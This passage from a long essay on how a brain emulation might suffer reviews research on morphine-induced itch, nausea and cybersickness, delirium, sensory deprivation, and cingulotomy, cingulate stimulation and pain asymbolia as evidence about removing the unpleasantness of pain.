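Morphine relieves pain but often causes itch, especially when doctors inject it around the spinal cord. *Morphine acts on spinal dynorphin neurons to cause itch through disinhibition* (Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, 2021) describes the itch as a very common and debilitating side effect in women who have epidurals during labour and in patients who receive spinal morphine for surgery. Doctors often prescribe antihistamines for it, on the theory that morphine makes mast cells release histamine.

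Nguyen and colleagues found that this explanation was wrong for spinal morphine in mice. Morphine caused the itch by quietening the inhibitory dorsal horn neurons that make dynorphin, so they stopped suppressing the itch signal. In the two-channel example, this would be a fall in w. Drugs that activate the kappa receptor, which dynorphin normally acts on, relieved the itch in mice and monkeys.

Other laboratories agree that morphine causes itch by suppressing inhibitory neurons, but disagree about which ones. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Central opioid receptors mediate morphine-induced itch and chronic itch via disinhibition*, found that deleting the mu-opioid receptor from inhibitory neurons in mice eliminated the scratching. *Neuropeptide Y neurons mediate opioid-induced itch by disinhibiting GRP-GRPR microcircuits* (2025) traces the effect to inhibitory cells that release neuropeptide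 Y rather than dynorphin. *Gastrin-releasing peptide receptors in the central nervous system* summarises an older account, in which one form of the mu receptor attaches to GRPR, so that morphine can activate the itch neurons directly, without involving inhibitory cells.

The circuit may also differ in primates. In monkeys, a drug that blocks GRPR did not stop scratching caused by an opioid, and an opioid blocker did not stop scratching caused by gastrin-releasing peptide. *Distinct functions of opioid-related peptides and gastrin-releasing peptide in regulating itch* concludes that the two systems cause itch independently. The details of the mouse circuit therefore may not apply to an emulated person.

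Wang and colleagues also found that when they deleted the mu receptor from sensory neurons with TRPV1, morphine relieved pain less well but caused as much itch as before. This may be the most useful result for a programmer, because it suggests that at least some of the relief and the itch come from different cells. A simulated opioid that acted only on nociceptors might relieve an emulation's pain without weakening its inhibitory interneurons, which no real injection can do as precisely.

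Opioids that activate the mu receptor are also a poor treatment for existing itch. *Keratinocyte-TRPV1 sensory neuron interactions in a genetically controllable mouse model* (2025) describes mice with severe chronic itch in one area of skin. Gabapentin, a drug for nerve pain, and nalfurafine, which activates the kappa receptor, both significantly reduced their scratching, but morphine did not. Japanese doctors give nalfurafine to dialysis patients with severe itch. But activating kappa receptors in the brain tends to make people feel worse, so a programmer copying the treatment would do better to confine it to the spinal cord.

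### People with itch but little pain

A few cases suggest that something similar to the mouse results can happen in people. In 2002, the neurologist Anne Louise Oaklander and colleagues described a 39-year-old woman who developed an unbearable itch on her forehead after shingles. Within a year she had painlessly scratched through her skull into her brain. Skin samples showed that the itchy area had lost 96 percent of its fine nerve endings, and she could feel little there apart from the itch.

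Oaklander and colleagues proposed several explanations. The woman's spinal and brainstem neurons might have lost the input that normally restrains itch, as in the mice, or they might have become overactive after losing most of their input of all kinds. Itch fibres from neighbouring skin might also have survived. A single case can't establish which explanation is right, but hers shows that itch can persist after pain fibres are lost.

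In 2018, Juan Salvatierra and colleagues described a person whose mutation in Nav1.9, another sodium channel in sensory neurons, caused debilitating itch and altered pain perception. Other people with the same mutation cannot feel pain. Mice with the equivalent mutation scratched more than usual. But the mutation makes the channel overactive, so it may cause itch by activating itch fibres directly, rather than by removing pain that would otherwise suppress itch.

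People without the sodium channel Nav1.7, such as Paul, may be closer to the mice whose nociceptors the researchers killed, because the defect disables their nociceptors much more broadly. Sandberg's proposal to leave out the signals that correspond to pain could describe either situation. If the programmer silences every nociceptor, including the itch fibres, itch from the skin should stop. If the programmer considers itch harmless and spares those fibres, the emulation could end up like the mice that scratched themselves raw.

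### Scratching and felt itch

Mice can't report an itch, and scratching is an uncertain sign of one. Around 1900, the physiologist Charles Sherrington studied dogs whose spinal cords he had cut in the neck. When he tickled a dog's shoulder, a hind leg scratched, although no signal from the skin could reach the brain. An emulated spinal cord might likewise make a virtual leg scratch without anyone feeling an itch.

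Avoidance is better evidence than scratching that itch feels bad to an animal. When researchers use light to activate the itch fibres of mice, the mice show avoidance behaviour as well as scratching. The parabrachial alarm neurons also respond to itch, so the signal reaches parts of the brain involved in distress. None of this proves that the mice that lost glutamate felt worse overall. They had less pain and probably more itch, and nobody knows how a mouse would weigh one against the other.

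It is also unclear whether removing affect would make itch bearable. Brain scans show that itch activates the insula and anterior cingulate cortex, as pain does, so disabling these regions might make an itch less unpleasant. But this shared activity is only weak evidence that itch and pain have the same mechanism, as it was for rejection and pain.

### An emulation without skin

In these experiments, pain suppresses itch mainly in the spinal cord, but most proposals for emulation focus on the brain. An emulated brain with no spinal cord would lack the dorsal horn, where this suppression occurs. If the programmer also supplied no itch signals, removing pain would release no itch.

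An emulation with pain removed might still itch. *Chronic itch induced by thalamic deep brain stimulation* describes a woman whose pain improved dramatically after surgeons implanted an electrode in her thalamus, but who then developed chronic itch. The case report argues that itch can begin in the brain with no signal from itch fibres in the skin. People also start to itch when they see someone else scratching. Some amputees feel an itch in the missing limb that they can't scratch, and an emulation without a body couldn't scratch an itch either.

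An emulation with a spinal cord and virtual skin would be at greater risk of itch, particularly if its builders copied only the wiring. Inhibitory interneurons in the spinal cord suppress itch partly by releasing dynorphin. A model of the wiring alone would lack dynorphin, so it might suppress itch too weakly even before the programmer removed any pain.

The mouse experiments suggest that a programmer could remove itch by silencing the GRPR neurons in the emulated spinal cord along with the nociceptors. This would be risky in a living animal, because itch helps it notice ticks, lice and irritating plants, but an emulation need not encounter any of these. The programmer would have to limit the change to the spinal cord, since neurons in several parts of the brain use the same receptor for other purposes.

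## Nausea, cybersickness and disorientation

Morphine often causes nausea and itching, and some patients would rather have the pain. In 1999, Alex Macario and colleagues asked 101 patients awaiting surgery to rank unpleasant outcomes that can follow an anaesthetic. On average, they most wanted to avoid vomiting, even more than pain from the incision.

Most nausea comes either from poisons and gut signals, which the brain detects through the blood and the vagus nerve, or from a mismatch between sensed movement and what the brain expects. The second kind needs neither a stomach nor real movement, so an emulation in a badly built virtual world might feel seasick for as long as the program ran. It might also lose track of where it was or what was happening to it, which can be distressing even without nausea.

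### Poisons, the gut and the area postrema

The area postrema, a small structure in the brainstem, lies outside the blood-brain barrier, so its neurons can detect chemicals in the blood. The vagus nerve carries signals from the gut. *Sensory signals for nausea* (Hu, Loureiro and Zhang, 2025) explains that irritants can make cells in the gut lining release serotonin, which stimulates the nerve's endings. Cutting the branches of the vagus nerve that serve the gut prevents nausea from several swallowed toxins but not from motion.

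*Area Postrema Cell Types that Mediate Nausea-Associated Behaviors* (Zhang, Kaye and colleagues, 2021) identified seven types of neuron in the area postrema of mice, four excitatory and three inhibitory. Mice can't vomit, so the researchers measured avoidance. They gave thirsty mice cherry- or grape-flavoured water and then activated one group of neurons with a drug. Two days later, the mice could choose between the flavours.

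Mice avoided a flavour if researchers had paired it with activating neurons that have the receptor for GLP-1, the gut hormone that some weight-loss drugs imitate. Activating either of two smaller groups of these neurons, including one with a receptor called GFRAL, had the same effect, but activating a different type of excitatory neuron did not. When the researchers killed the neurons with the GLP-1 receptor, mice no longer avoided flavours paired with lithium chloride or a bacterial toxin. They still avoided a flavour paired with the cancer drug cisplatin, so the brain must have another way to detect that drug's effects.

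The neurons that caused avoidance send fibres to the part of the parabrachial nucleus that contains the CGRP alarm neurons. Silencing the alarm neurons in an emulation might therefore weaken nausea as well as some pain, itch and fear.

Activity in the GFRAL neurons doesn't always mean that an animal feels sick. The preprint *Functional segregation of body-brain signals in the area postrema* (López-Cruz, Figueredo Burgos and colleagues, 2026) reports the first recordings from these cells in behaving mice. The cells responded about as strongly when hungry mice drank a fat solution as when mice received lithium chloride, but the mice that drank fat showed no distress and drank just as much of it in later sessions. A programmer who monitored only these cells in an emulation could mistake the response to a fatty meal for nausea.

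An emulation with no gut and no simulated poisons in its blood should be fairly safe from this kind of nausea. Some of the vagal fibres that detect irritants and painful stretching of the gut may also count as nociceptors, in which case input removal would silence them anyway. But if an emulation's cells became more sensitive to the stress hormone GDF15 after months without it, a sudden return to normal levels might cause nausea. Hu and colleagues describe evidence that women with low levels of GDF15 before pregnancy are more sensitive to the surge produced by the fetus and placenta, and are more likely to become severely sick.

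Opioids are a poor remedy for nausea, but removing affect might work better. In 2013, Vitaly Napadow and colleagues scanned the brains of women who felt sick while watching moving stripes. Stronger nausea came with sustained activity in several regions, including the insula and anterior cingulate cortex. But this is only weak evidence that disabling those regions would stop nausea.

### A circuit for motion sickness

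Motion sickness begins in the vestibular system, which senses balance. Each inner ear has three semicircular canals, which detect rotation, and two otolith organs, which detect gravity and straight-line acceleration. Their signals go to the vestibular nuclei in the brainstem.

Machuca Márquez, Sánchez-Benito and colleagues (2023), in *Vestibular CCK signaling drives motion sickness-like behavior in mice*, traced a path from these nuclei to the alarm neurons. In their preprint, *Vestibular CCK signaling drives motion-induced malaise*, they spun mice four times for about a minute, with a force of 4 g. Afterwards, the mice moved and ate less, and their body temperature fell by as much as 4 degrees Celsius. They also avoided sugar water they had drunk in sessions with spinning.

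The researchers produced all of these effects without spinning the mice, by using light to activate vestibular neurons that make the signalling molecule cholecystokinin (CCK). When they activated only the neurons' endings in the parabrachial nucleus, the mice avoided the sugar water and cooled down, but moved and ate normally. Spinning activated about a quarter of the CGRP alarm neurons. A drug that blocks one of the CCK receptors halved that share and stopped the mice from avoiding the sugar water.

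Machuca-Márquez and colleagues point out that they didn't check for the grimace-like gapes that rodents make when a taste disgusts them, so the mice may have avoided the sugar water without finding it disgusting. The experiment is good evidence that balance signals and the alarm neurons are connected, but weaker evidence that the connection makes a mouse feel sick.

### Sensory conflict as a calculation

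People can get motion sick sitting in a cinema, even though their balance organs detect no movement. *Motion sickness adaptation* (Reason, 1978) attributes motion sickness to a mismatch between the signals from the senses and those the brain has learned to expect. Charles Oman turned this idea into a mathematical model in *Sensory Conflict in Motion Sickness*.

*Beyond sensory conflict* sets out the steps. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it keeps a copy. From this copy and an internal model of the body, it predicts how the body will move and what the eyes and balance organs should report. It then compares the prediction with the signals that arrive:

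conflict = actual signal − expected signal

The brain uses the conflict to correct its estimate of how the body is moving. In Oman's model, the conflict also causes sickness.

In this theory, the brain compares sensory signals with the signals it expects, so the eyes and the balance organs can disagree without making anyone sick. If someone turns at a steady speed in a lit room, the signal from the semicircular canals fades while the view keeps moving. This doesn't usually cause sickness, presumably because the brain has learned to expect it. The theory also explains why drivers get sick less often than passengers. *Sensory and motor conflict in motion sickness* (1983) notes that voluntary movements rarely make people sick, and that people adapt as motion becomes more predictable.

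A mouse experiment by Wan, Cao and colleagues, *The Neural Mechanism of Motion Sickness Alleviation by Anticipatory Sound* (2026), fits this account. They spun mice for 40 seconds a day for ten days. Some mice heard a burst of noise just before each spin started and stopped, while others heard it at random times. From the sixth day, the warned mice circled less after the spin, and on the last day they also ate more. Their body temperature still fell, so the warning helped with only some of the effects. The warning seems to work through inhibitory signals from the central amygdala to the vestibular nuclei. Disabling an emulated mouse's amygdala to reduce its fear might therefore remove some of its protection against motion sickness.

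Suppose an emulated woman looks around her virtual kitchen. When she turns her head at 60 degrees a second, her view turns to match. But her programmers never connected her balance organs to her movements, so they always signal zero rotation. Her brain predicts a signal of 60, so the conflict is 0 − 60 = −60 degrees a second. If she spends ten seconds of every minute turning her head at this speed, the average size of the conflict is 10 degrees a second.

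Sickness usually builds up, so a simple model needs to add new conflict to what remains of the old:

sickness now = 0.9 × sickness a minute ago + 0.1 × average size of conflict

The numbers are invented. The first term makes sickness fade by a tenth each minute, and the second adds 1 for the woman. Suppose she feels nauseous once the total reaches 6. After some weeks, her brain might learn to expect a signal of only 30 when she turns her head, which would halve the conflict.

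| Minutes in the kitchen | Sickness on the first day | Sickness after partial adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 9.6 | 4.8 |

On the first day, she becomes nauseous in the ninth minute. If she sits still after half an hour, she needs about five minutes to recover. After partial adaptation, her sickness cannot rise above 5, so she doesn't feel nauseous.

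If she had adapted completely, repairing the fault would make her ill again. Her brain would expect a balance signal of zero when she turned her head, but it would receive 60. Sailors and astronauts have a similar problem when they return to solid ground.

People differ widely in how easily they get motion sick, perhaps partly because their sickness fades at different rates. *Motion sickness is a complex syndrome* explains that someone whose symptoms fade quickly may never get much worse, while someone who is only moderately sensitive but whose symptoms fade slowly gets steadily sicker. If the woman's sickness faded by half each minute instead of by a tenth, it would never rise above 2.

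Oman's own model also includes a slower process that makes people who already feel sick more sensitive to further conflict. When he reviewed the theory in 1990, in *Motion sickness*, nobody had found a neuron that signals the conflict. Kathleen Cullen's laboratory has since recorded monkey neurons that respond strongly when something else moves the animal's head, but much less when the animal moves it the same way itself. Oman and Cullen suggested in 2014 that such cells might supply the conflict signal, though the recordings don't show that the cells cause nausea.

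### Postural instability and people without balance organs

Stoffregen and Riccio (1991), in *An Ecological Critique of the Sensory Conflict Theory of Motion Sickness*, argued that the brain has no good reason to expect its senses to agree, because in ordinary life they often don't. They proposed instead that people get sick when they go too long without being able to control their posture, as when a ship's passenger hasn't yet learned to stand on a rolling deck.

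This theory predicts that people will become unsteady before they feel ill. Stoffregen and James Smart reported this in 1998, after having people stand in a room whose walls moved slightly. Those who later became sick had already swayed differently from the rest. But sensory conflict could also cause unsteadiness before illness, so the order of events doesn't show which theory is right.

People without working balance organs are harder for the postural theory to explain, because they are less steady than other people yet rarely get motion sick. *Estimating the sensorimotor components of cybersickness* reports that people with damage to these organs don't become ill in front of a rotating visual field that sickens healthy people. In the late 1950s and 1960s, the US Navy and NASA studied 11 deaf men, most of whom had lost their balance organs to meningitis. According to NASA's history of the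 project, the men played cards during a rough sea crossing while the researchers became too seasick to continue the experiment.

Sensory conflict theory can explain why people without working balance organs resist motion sickness if their brains stopped expecting balance signals long ago. But their resistance may not be complete. In 1999, Walter Johnson and colleagues found that some of them felt sick when they tilted their heads repeatedly inside a rotating drum. Sensory conflict theory has better evidence overall and makes more precise predictions about a virtual body. Both theories, though, predict trouble for an emulation whose virtual body doesn't respond as its brain expects.

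### How sick people get in headsets

Motion sickness from a virtual reality headset is called cybersickness. Researchers usually measure it with the Simulator Sickness Questionnaire, which Robert Kennedy and colleagues published in 1993 using data from military flight simulators. People rate 16 symptoms from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). The symptoms fall into three overlapping groups: nausea, eye problems and disorientation. To get the total score, researchers add the scores for the three groups and multiply the sum by 3.74.

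Some symptoms count twice, such as nausea, which belongs to both the nausea group and the disorientation group. Someone with slight nausea and slight eyestrain therefore gets 3 points before the multiplication and a total of about 11. The highest possible score is about 236.

In 2020, Dimitrios Saredakis and colleagues combined 55 studies of people using virtual reality headsets, with just over 3,000 participants in total. The average score on the Simulator Sickness Questionnaire was 28, and it was higher for games. This is far below the maximum, but some earlier researchers considered any simulator that scored above 20 bad. That standard came from military pilots, who may tolerate motion better than most people. The questionnaire also counts tiredness and eyestrain, which some participants may have had before they put on the headset.

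Some people also become very ill, which an average can obscure. In the studies that reported dropout, an average of about 16 percent of participants left early. *Joint and individual effectiveness of galvanic cutaneous stimulation and tactile stimulation* mentions dropout rates as high as 30 percent in simulator studies. Some people leave for other reasons, but being able to leave must prevent a good deal of suffering in these experiments.

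Delay is one cause of conflict in a headset. If a user turns her head at 100 degrees a second and the picture arrives 50 milliseconds late, the view lags 5 degrees behind her head. The evidence on delay is mixed. Researchers at Clemson University found that adding a constant delay made little difference to sickness, but a changing delay made people sicker. This makes sense if the brain can learn to allow for a constant delay.

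Most people also adapt to headsets. In 2008, Peter Howarth and Simon Hodder reported that sickness declined over ten sessions of a virtual reality game, whether the sessions were a day or a week apart.

### Why an emulation cannot take the headset off

A person who feels ill in a virtual reality headset can take it off, but an emulation has only the virtual world, and its programmers decide when to switch that world off. Closing its virtual eyes would help only partly, because its brain would still expect a balance signal whenever it sent a command to turn the head.

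The programmers could also make her sick by moving her themselves. *The role of vision in sensory integration models for predicting motion perception* (2024) points out that mismatches are most likely when something outside a person moves them in a way they can't fully anticipate. Dragging her virtual body across the room to test the graphics would be an example.

The emulation's speed also affects how long the delay and any nausea last for it. If it ran ten times as fast as a living brain and the graphics program took 20 milliseconds to draw each view, the emulation would experience a delay of 200 milliseconds. If a technician took an hour to fix a fault, the emulation could be nauseous for what it experienced as ten hours. Running it slowly would shorten both, and the delay would become almost imperceptible.

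Restarting the emulation from the same recording every morning would prevent it from adapting. The simplest protection would be a control that lets the emulation pause the program or return to a still, familiar room, though it might be too confused to use the control.

### Delirium

Illness, surgery or drugs can cause delirium, a sudden disturbance of attention and awareness. People may not know where they are, and some see things that aren't there or believe their nurses want to kill them. A flawed brain scan or faulty sensory input might produce something similar in an emulation.

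In 2002, William Breitbart and colleagues studied 154 cancer patients who had delirium in hospital. They interviewed the 101 who recovered fully, 54 of whom remembered the delirium. Those 54 rated their distress at 3.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4. Patients with delusions were more likely to be highly distressed. Patients who had been quiet and drowsy were just as distressed as those who had been agitated, so calm behaviour in an emulation would be weak evidence that it wasn't distressed.

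In 2009, Eduardo Bruera and colleagues reported similar results from 99 people with advanced cancer. Of these, 73 remembered being delirious, and 59 of them said it had been distressing. Some of their distress may have come from their illness, but many of the experiences patients describe, such as being held prisoner, are frightening in themselves.

Relatives may suffer even more than patients. In Breitbart's study, they rated their own distress at 3.75. *Delirium in the Acute Care Setting From the Families Perspective* describes a small Portuguese study in which families were also more distressed than the patients. A family's distress is a poor guide to what the patient feels, and a programmer watching a confused emulation could misjudge its distress in the same way.

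Nearly half of the patients Breitbart interviewed remembered nothing of their delirium, but they may still have suffered at the time. If programmers restored an emulation from a copy made before it became confused, it wouldn't remember the episode, but this wouldn't undo any distress it had already felt.

Pain relief could make matters worse, because opioids can cause delirium. Nor would silencing nociceptors correct a false belief about where one is.

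### Unreality and sensory deprivation

Depersonalisation is the feeling of being detached from one's own body or thoughts, and derealisation is the feeling that the world is unreal. Unlike many people with delirium, people with either usually know that the feeling is false, but the feeling can still be very unpleasant.

Balance signals seem to help prevent people from feeling that they or their surroundings are unreal. In 2006, researchers in London reported that 50 people with inner-ear disease had these feelings more often and more severely than 121 healthy people. Some healthy people also felt unreal when the researchers ran water into their ears to stimulate the balance organs. *From Reflexes to Prediction* (2026) says that dizzy patients complain of a body that no longer feels reliable. An emulation with poor balance signals might have the same complaint, though it would be right to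 think that its simulated surroundings weren't real.

Removing most of an emulated brain's sensory input may be no better. In the 1950s, psychologists at McGill University paid male students to lie on a bed wearing translucent goggles, gloves and cardboard cuffs. The pay was good and the students could leave when they liked, but few lasted more than two or three days. Many had hallucinations, and some felt detached from their bodies.

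Expectations may explain part of this. In 1964, Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe put people alone in an ordinary room for four hours. Those who had first signed a frightening release form and seen a "panic button" reported more of the supposed effects of sensory deprivation than the others. Short periods with little input can also be pleasant. A 2018 study by Feinstein found that an hour in a flotation tank reduced anxiety in 50 people with anxiety and stress disorders. But they had chosen to float and knew when it would end. An emulation that woke with no input, and no idea why, would be much worse off.

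### What to do with the balance signal

To prevent motion sickness, a simulated environment has to match vision, balance and the sense of limb position to the commands the brain sends to its muscles. Delays should be short and constant. Deleting the balance signal might be an easier solution, since people without balance organs rarely get motion sick, but the result would depend on how the programmers deleted it.

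In a healthy person, the nerve fibres from the semicircular canals fire all the time. In monkeys, they fire about 90 times a second when the head is still. Turning the head to the left raises the rate on the left side and lowers it on the right. The signal for zero rotation is therefore steady firing, which is very different from no signal.

| Balance signal | Nearest human case | Likely effect |
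|---|---|---|
| Resting rate on both sides | Sitting still in a headset | Nausea when the view moves |
| One side silent | Sudden loss of one balance organ | Violent spinning and vomiting |
| Both sides silent | Sudden loss of both organs | Unsteadiness, blurred vision and perhaps nausea |
| Matched to movement | Ordinary life | Little sickness |

In 1952, an American doctor described in the *New England Journal of Medicine* how the antibiotic streptomycin had destroyed the function of both his balance organs. At first, every movement in bed made him dizzy and nauseous, and closing his eyes made it worse. The balance organs normally help the eyes stay on target when the head moves. Without them, even his pulse made the print jump when he tried to read, so he had to brace his head against the bars of the bed. He gradually learned to get about using his eyes and the feeling in his muscles.

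Silencing the balance organs in both inner ears of an emulated adult would probably cause immediate disorientation, and perhaps nausea. The emulation might later become resistant to motion sickness, unless the programmers had frozen the connections between its neurons.

Supplying the right signal is probably easier than dealing with these effects. The program must already track the virtual head's movement to draw the view, and it could use the same data to calculate the signals from the semicircular canals. It would also have to simulate gravity, because otolith signals indicating no force would correspond to weightlessness, which makes roughly two thirds of astronauts sick in their first few days in space.

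The right balance signal also depends on whose brain is emulated. An emulation of one of the deaf men who played cards through the rough crossing would expect no balance signal, so even an accurate signal might make it seasick.

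## Surgery and injury that make pain less distressing

Brain scans often show activity in the insula and anterior cingulate cortex when people are in pain, and also when they feel sick, itchy, breathless or rejected. If activity there makes all these states unpleasant, a programmer could relieve much of an emulation's suffering at once by disabling both regions. Scans can't show whether this would work. Better evidence comes from people who have lost part of these regions to surgery, a stroke or an infection.

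### Cingulotomy

Surgeons have deliberately damaged the anterior cingulate cortex since 1948, at first to treat obsessions, depression and anxiety. The operation, called cingulotomy, later became a last resort for severe pain. *The cingulum* (Kollenburg, Arnts and colleagues, 2024) describes the current method. Surgeons drill a small hole in each side of the skull, use an MRI scan to guide an electrode into the cingulate, and heat its tip to about 80°C for 60 to 90 seconds. The heat destroys a small piece of cortex and part of the cingulum, a bundle of fibres that connects the region to others.

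In 1962, the American neurosurgeons Eldon Foltz and Lowell White reported the results of cingulotomy in 16 patients with severe pain, six of whom had cancer. The title of their paper has "relief" in quotation marks, and most of the patients did still feel pain afterwards, but these patients said that it no longer worried them or that it was "not particularly bothersome". Three months after surgery, six of the ten patients without cancer had good or excellent results.

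This is the best-known human precedent for affect removal, but the evidence is weak. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* points out that nobody measured these patients' responses to a controlled painful stimulus. The main sign of success was that they had no opioid withdrawal symptoms. The paper found only two later studies that tested a patient with painful heat or cold after cingulotomy. In both, the patient rated the pain as more intense and more unpleasant than before.

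Kollenburg and colleagues pooled the results of 24 studies. They counted patients as responders if their pain scores or use of painkillers fell by at least 30 percent, or if the original researchers described the result as something like "good" or "excellent".

| Time since cingulotomy | Responders with cancer pain | Responders with other pain |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | 63 of 99 (64%) | 27 of 53 (51%) |
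| 3 to 6 months | 15 of 35 (43%) | 28 of 53 (53%) |
| A year or more | 9 of 11 (82%) | 90 of 118 (76%) |

The high figures after a year probably don't mean that the operation works better with time, because each row combines different studies and leaves out patients who had died or dropped out. Following one group is more informative. Among 15 cancer patients in Taiwan, 12 had meaningful relief after a week and 10 after a month. By six months, 10 were still alive, and five of them had relief. *Cingulotomy for Intractable Pain* (McBenedict, Hauwanga and colleagues, 2024) gives three months to a year as the typical duration of relief. When pain returns in a cancer patient, it is often unclear whether the operation has stopped working or the cancer has spread. A second operation helps about half of those who have one.

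These studies also had no sham operations for comparison, and most recorded only a single pain score. Such a score combines the strength of the pain with its unpleasantness, so a drop doesn't show which of the two changed.

The two patients who found heat or cold more painful after surgery are hard to reconcile with the idea that cingulotomy removes unpleasantness. The operation may mainly stop people dwelling on their pain. In 2001, Ronald Cohen and colleagues reported that a year after surgery, most of their 12 patients still had considerable pain but ruminated about it less. If so, an emulated cook with a cingulotomy might worry less about a chronic backache but still find a burn on her palm very unpleasant.

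### Relief from other kinds of distress

Cingulotomy can also help people whose main problem isn't pain. In 2002, Darin Dougherty and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital reported on 44 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder that other treatments had not controlled. After an average of 32 months, 32 percent had responded and another 14 percent had partly responded. In a 2013 report on 64 patients from the same hospital, 35 percent had a full response after the first operation. After about five years, 47 percent had a full response, but almost half of the patients had had further surgery by then.

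The results for depression look similar. In 2008, Donald Shields and colleagues reported that about three quarters of 33 severely depressed patients had improved at least partly. About half of the 33 had needed a second operation, which damaged another part of the brain. None of these studies included a sham surgery group, so some patients may have improved for other reasons.

Kollenburg and colleagues note that pain usually improves within a month of cingulotomy, while obsessions can take more than six months to improve. They suggest that the delay may occur because the brain's wiring reorganises slowly. If so, cingulotomy does not work by disabling a single source of all distress, and an emulation whose connections could not change might get relief from pain but not from obsessions.

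There is less evidence about bodily states other than pain. McBenedict and colleagues mention a finding that damage to the cingulate eased withdrawal from addictive drugs. They also describe a 67-year-old man with mesothelioma, a cancer that usually affects the lining of the lungs. After cingulotomy, he used 80 percent less opioid medication, and both his pain and his breathlessness improved for the next two months. The operation might have made breathlessness itself less unpleasant, or it might have helped only by easing his pain or anxiety, both of which can worsen breathlessness. Whether people mind itch, nausea or thirst less after cingulotomy remains largely untested.

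### Costs to attention and initiative

Among the 420 patients in Kollenburg and colleagues' review, 13 had seizures and three had bleeding in the skull. At least 20 were confused for a few days. At least 29 had a "change in affect", a term that the original studies often didn't define and that may include improvements. The review found no serious complications in studies published since 2000, probably because MRI has made the operation more precise.

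McBenedict and colleagues point out that the claim that cingulotomy leaves thinking intact usually rests on the impressions of doctors and families. Subtler effects are easy to miss this way, and researchers who used formal tests found more problems. Cohen's patients had temporary problems with attention and planning, but they continued to have trouble forming intentions and producing responses spontaneously. The Taiwanese researchers also found attention problems on the Stroop test, in which a person names the colour of the ink a word is printed in while ignoring the word itself, such as "red" in blue ink.

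This loss of initiative may be connected to the relief, since someone who thinks less about pain may also think less about plans. Accepting the loss in return for relief may well be justified for a patient with a few months to live and pain that no drug controls. It is much harder to justify in an emulation whose pain the programmer could prevent by silencing nociceptors.

### Electrical stimulation of the cingulate

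Deep brain stimulation is less destructive. The surgeon implants electrodes in the cingulate and connects them to a battery-powered device, which delivers 130 pulses a second in most of these patients. Doctors can adjust the current or turn it off. Like Foltz and White's patients, these patients say that the pain bothers them less.

Kollenburg and colleagues found five studies of this treatment for pain, with 47 patients. Of those with usable results, 10 of 17 had responded within six months, and 8 of 14 after a year or more. In the largest study, 7 of the 11 patients assessed at six months had responded, but only 2 of the 8 assessed at three years. In another study, some patients whose pain scores had improved only modestly still asked to keep the stimulator on. They may have valued an effect that the pain scale didn't measure, though a placebo effect could also explain their request.

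Six of the 47 patients developed infections, and four had seizures. Two developed epilepsy that persisted after the stimulation stopped. A faithful emulation could also have seizures, though not wound infections. One patient became more apathetic, so stimulation may carry some of the same psychological risks as cingulotomy.

Stimulation for depression usually targets a lower part of the anterior cingulate, called the subgenual part. According to the review *Circuit based approaches to understanding the anterior cingulate*, treatments that stimulate the anterior cingulate work best against depression when they change activity in this part. In 2005, Helen Mayberg and colleagues reported lasting improvement in four of six patients. But in a later trial with 90 patients, only 20 percent of those given real stimulation had responded after six months, compared with 17 percent of those given sham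 stimulation. More patients improved over the following two years, when everyone received real stimulation.

Treatments for pain and depression target different parts of the cingulate. A programmer who disabled only the part that surgeons target to treat pain might leave an emulation's despair unchanged.

### Pain asymbolia

In 1928, Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a patient who could tell sharp from dull all over the body but was indifferent to pain. The patient also had trouble with language and inflicted injuries on themselves. They called the condition pain asymbolia. It is very rare, and *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the number of reported cases at about 30.

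The neurologist Norman Geschwind suggested in 1965 that pain asymbolia results from a broken connection. The secondary somatosensory cortex, which helps to register pain, sends signals through the rear of the insula to the amygdala. If a stroke damages this part of the insula, the person might still recognise pain but have no emotional reaction to it. In 1988, Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six stroke patients who seemed to fit this account. They could feel and identify painful stimuli but had little emotional reaction and made little effort to avoid them. Some also did not react to threatening gestures or words.

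Damage in these patients often extended beyond the insula, and the researchers tested them soon after their strokes. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* reports that nobody had replicated the finding. So it is uncertain which damage causes pain asymbolia, or how long the condition lasts.

The philosopher Nikola Grahek made these patients famous in his book *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*. In his view, pain is made of parts, and asymbolia removes the unpleasantness but leaves the sensation, which alone doesn't move a person to do anything.

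Colin Klein, another philosopher, disagreed in a 2015 paper. In his view, a pain is like a command to protect part of the body, and people with asymbolia still receive the command but have lost the ordinary concern for their bodies that would make them obey it. Klein's main evidence is that some of the patients are also indifferent to threats, whereas someone who had lost only the unpleasantness of pain should still flinch at a raised fist.

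Grahek could reply that people flinch at a raised fist partly because they expect the blow to hurt, so a patient who no longer finds pain unpleasant has less reason to fear the blow. But this doesn't fully explain indifference to a serious threat, since people also want to avoid death and disability. Evidence from six patients, some with language problems, isn't enough to settle the matter.

Klein's account makes asymbolia a much broader change than Grahek's does. If Klein is right, an emulation with asymbolia might also not care about losing a virtual hand or being unable to see. It might still grieve, because someone can stop caring about their own body and still care about other people.

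### Damage to the insula

Damage to the insula might reduce breathlessness as well as pain. In 2008, Daniela Schön and colleagues studied four people with damage to the right insula and four healthy people. They made breathing harder by adding resistance, and separately caused pain with cold water. The people with insula damage were less sensitive to both, and found the breathlessness in particular less unpleasant. This fits the reduced breathlessness of the three patients with tumours in the insula. But added resistance causes little air hunger, so the experiment provides little evidence about that feeling.

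Other patients with insula damage have become more sensitive to pain. Damage to the rear of the insula and the cortex next to it can cause severe pain with no source in the body. One patient with this condition killed himself to escape the pain, according to *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*. A programmer who disabled part of an emulation's insula to prevent suffering could therefore cause it instead.

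All these patients, like Berthier's, had damage to the insula on one side only, so the other side might have compensated. To find out whether the unpleasantness of pain depends on these regions, researchers needed someone who had lost them on both sides.

### Roger

A man whom researchers call Roger had a herpes infection in his brain at age 28. Across both hemispheres, it destroyed 90 percent of his insula, 99 percent of his anterior cingulate cortex and all of his amygdala. He can't form new memories normally and has lost his senses of smell and taste, but his intelligence, language and attention are normal.

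When Roger was 55, Justin Feinstein and colleagues tested his response to pain by putting his hand in circulating water at 0 degrees Celsius and asking him to keep it there as long as he could. They did this four times, on different days, and used comfortably warm water for comparison. A curtain hid his hand, and nobody told him in advance which water to expect.

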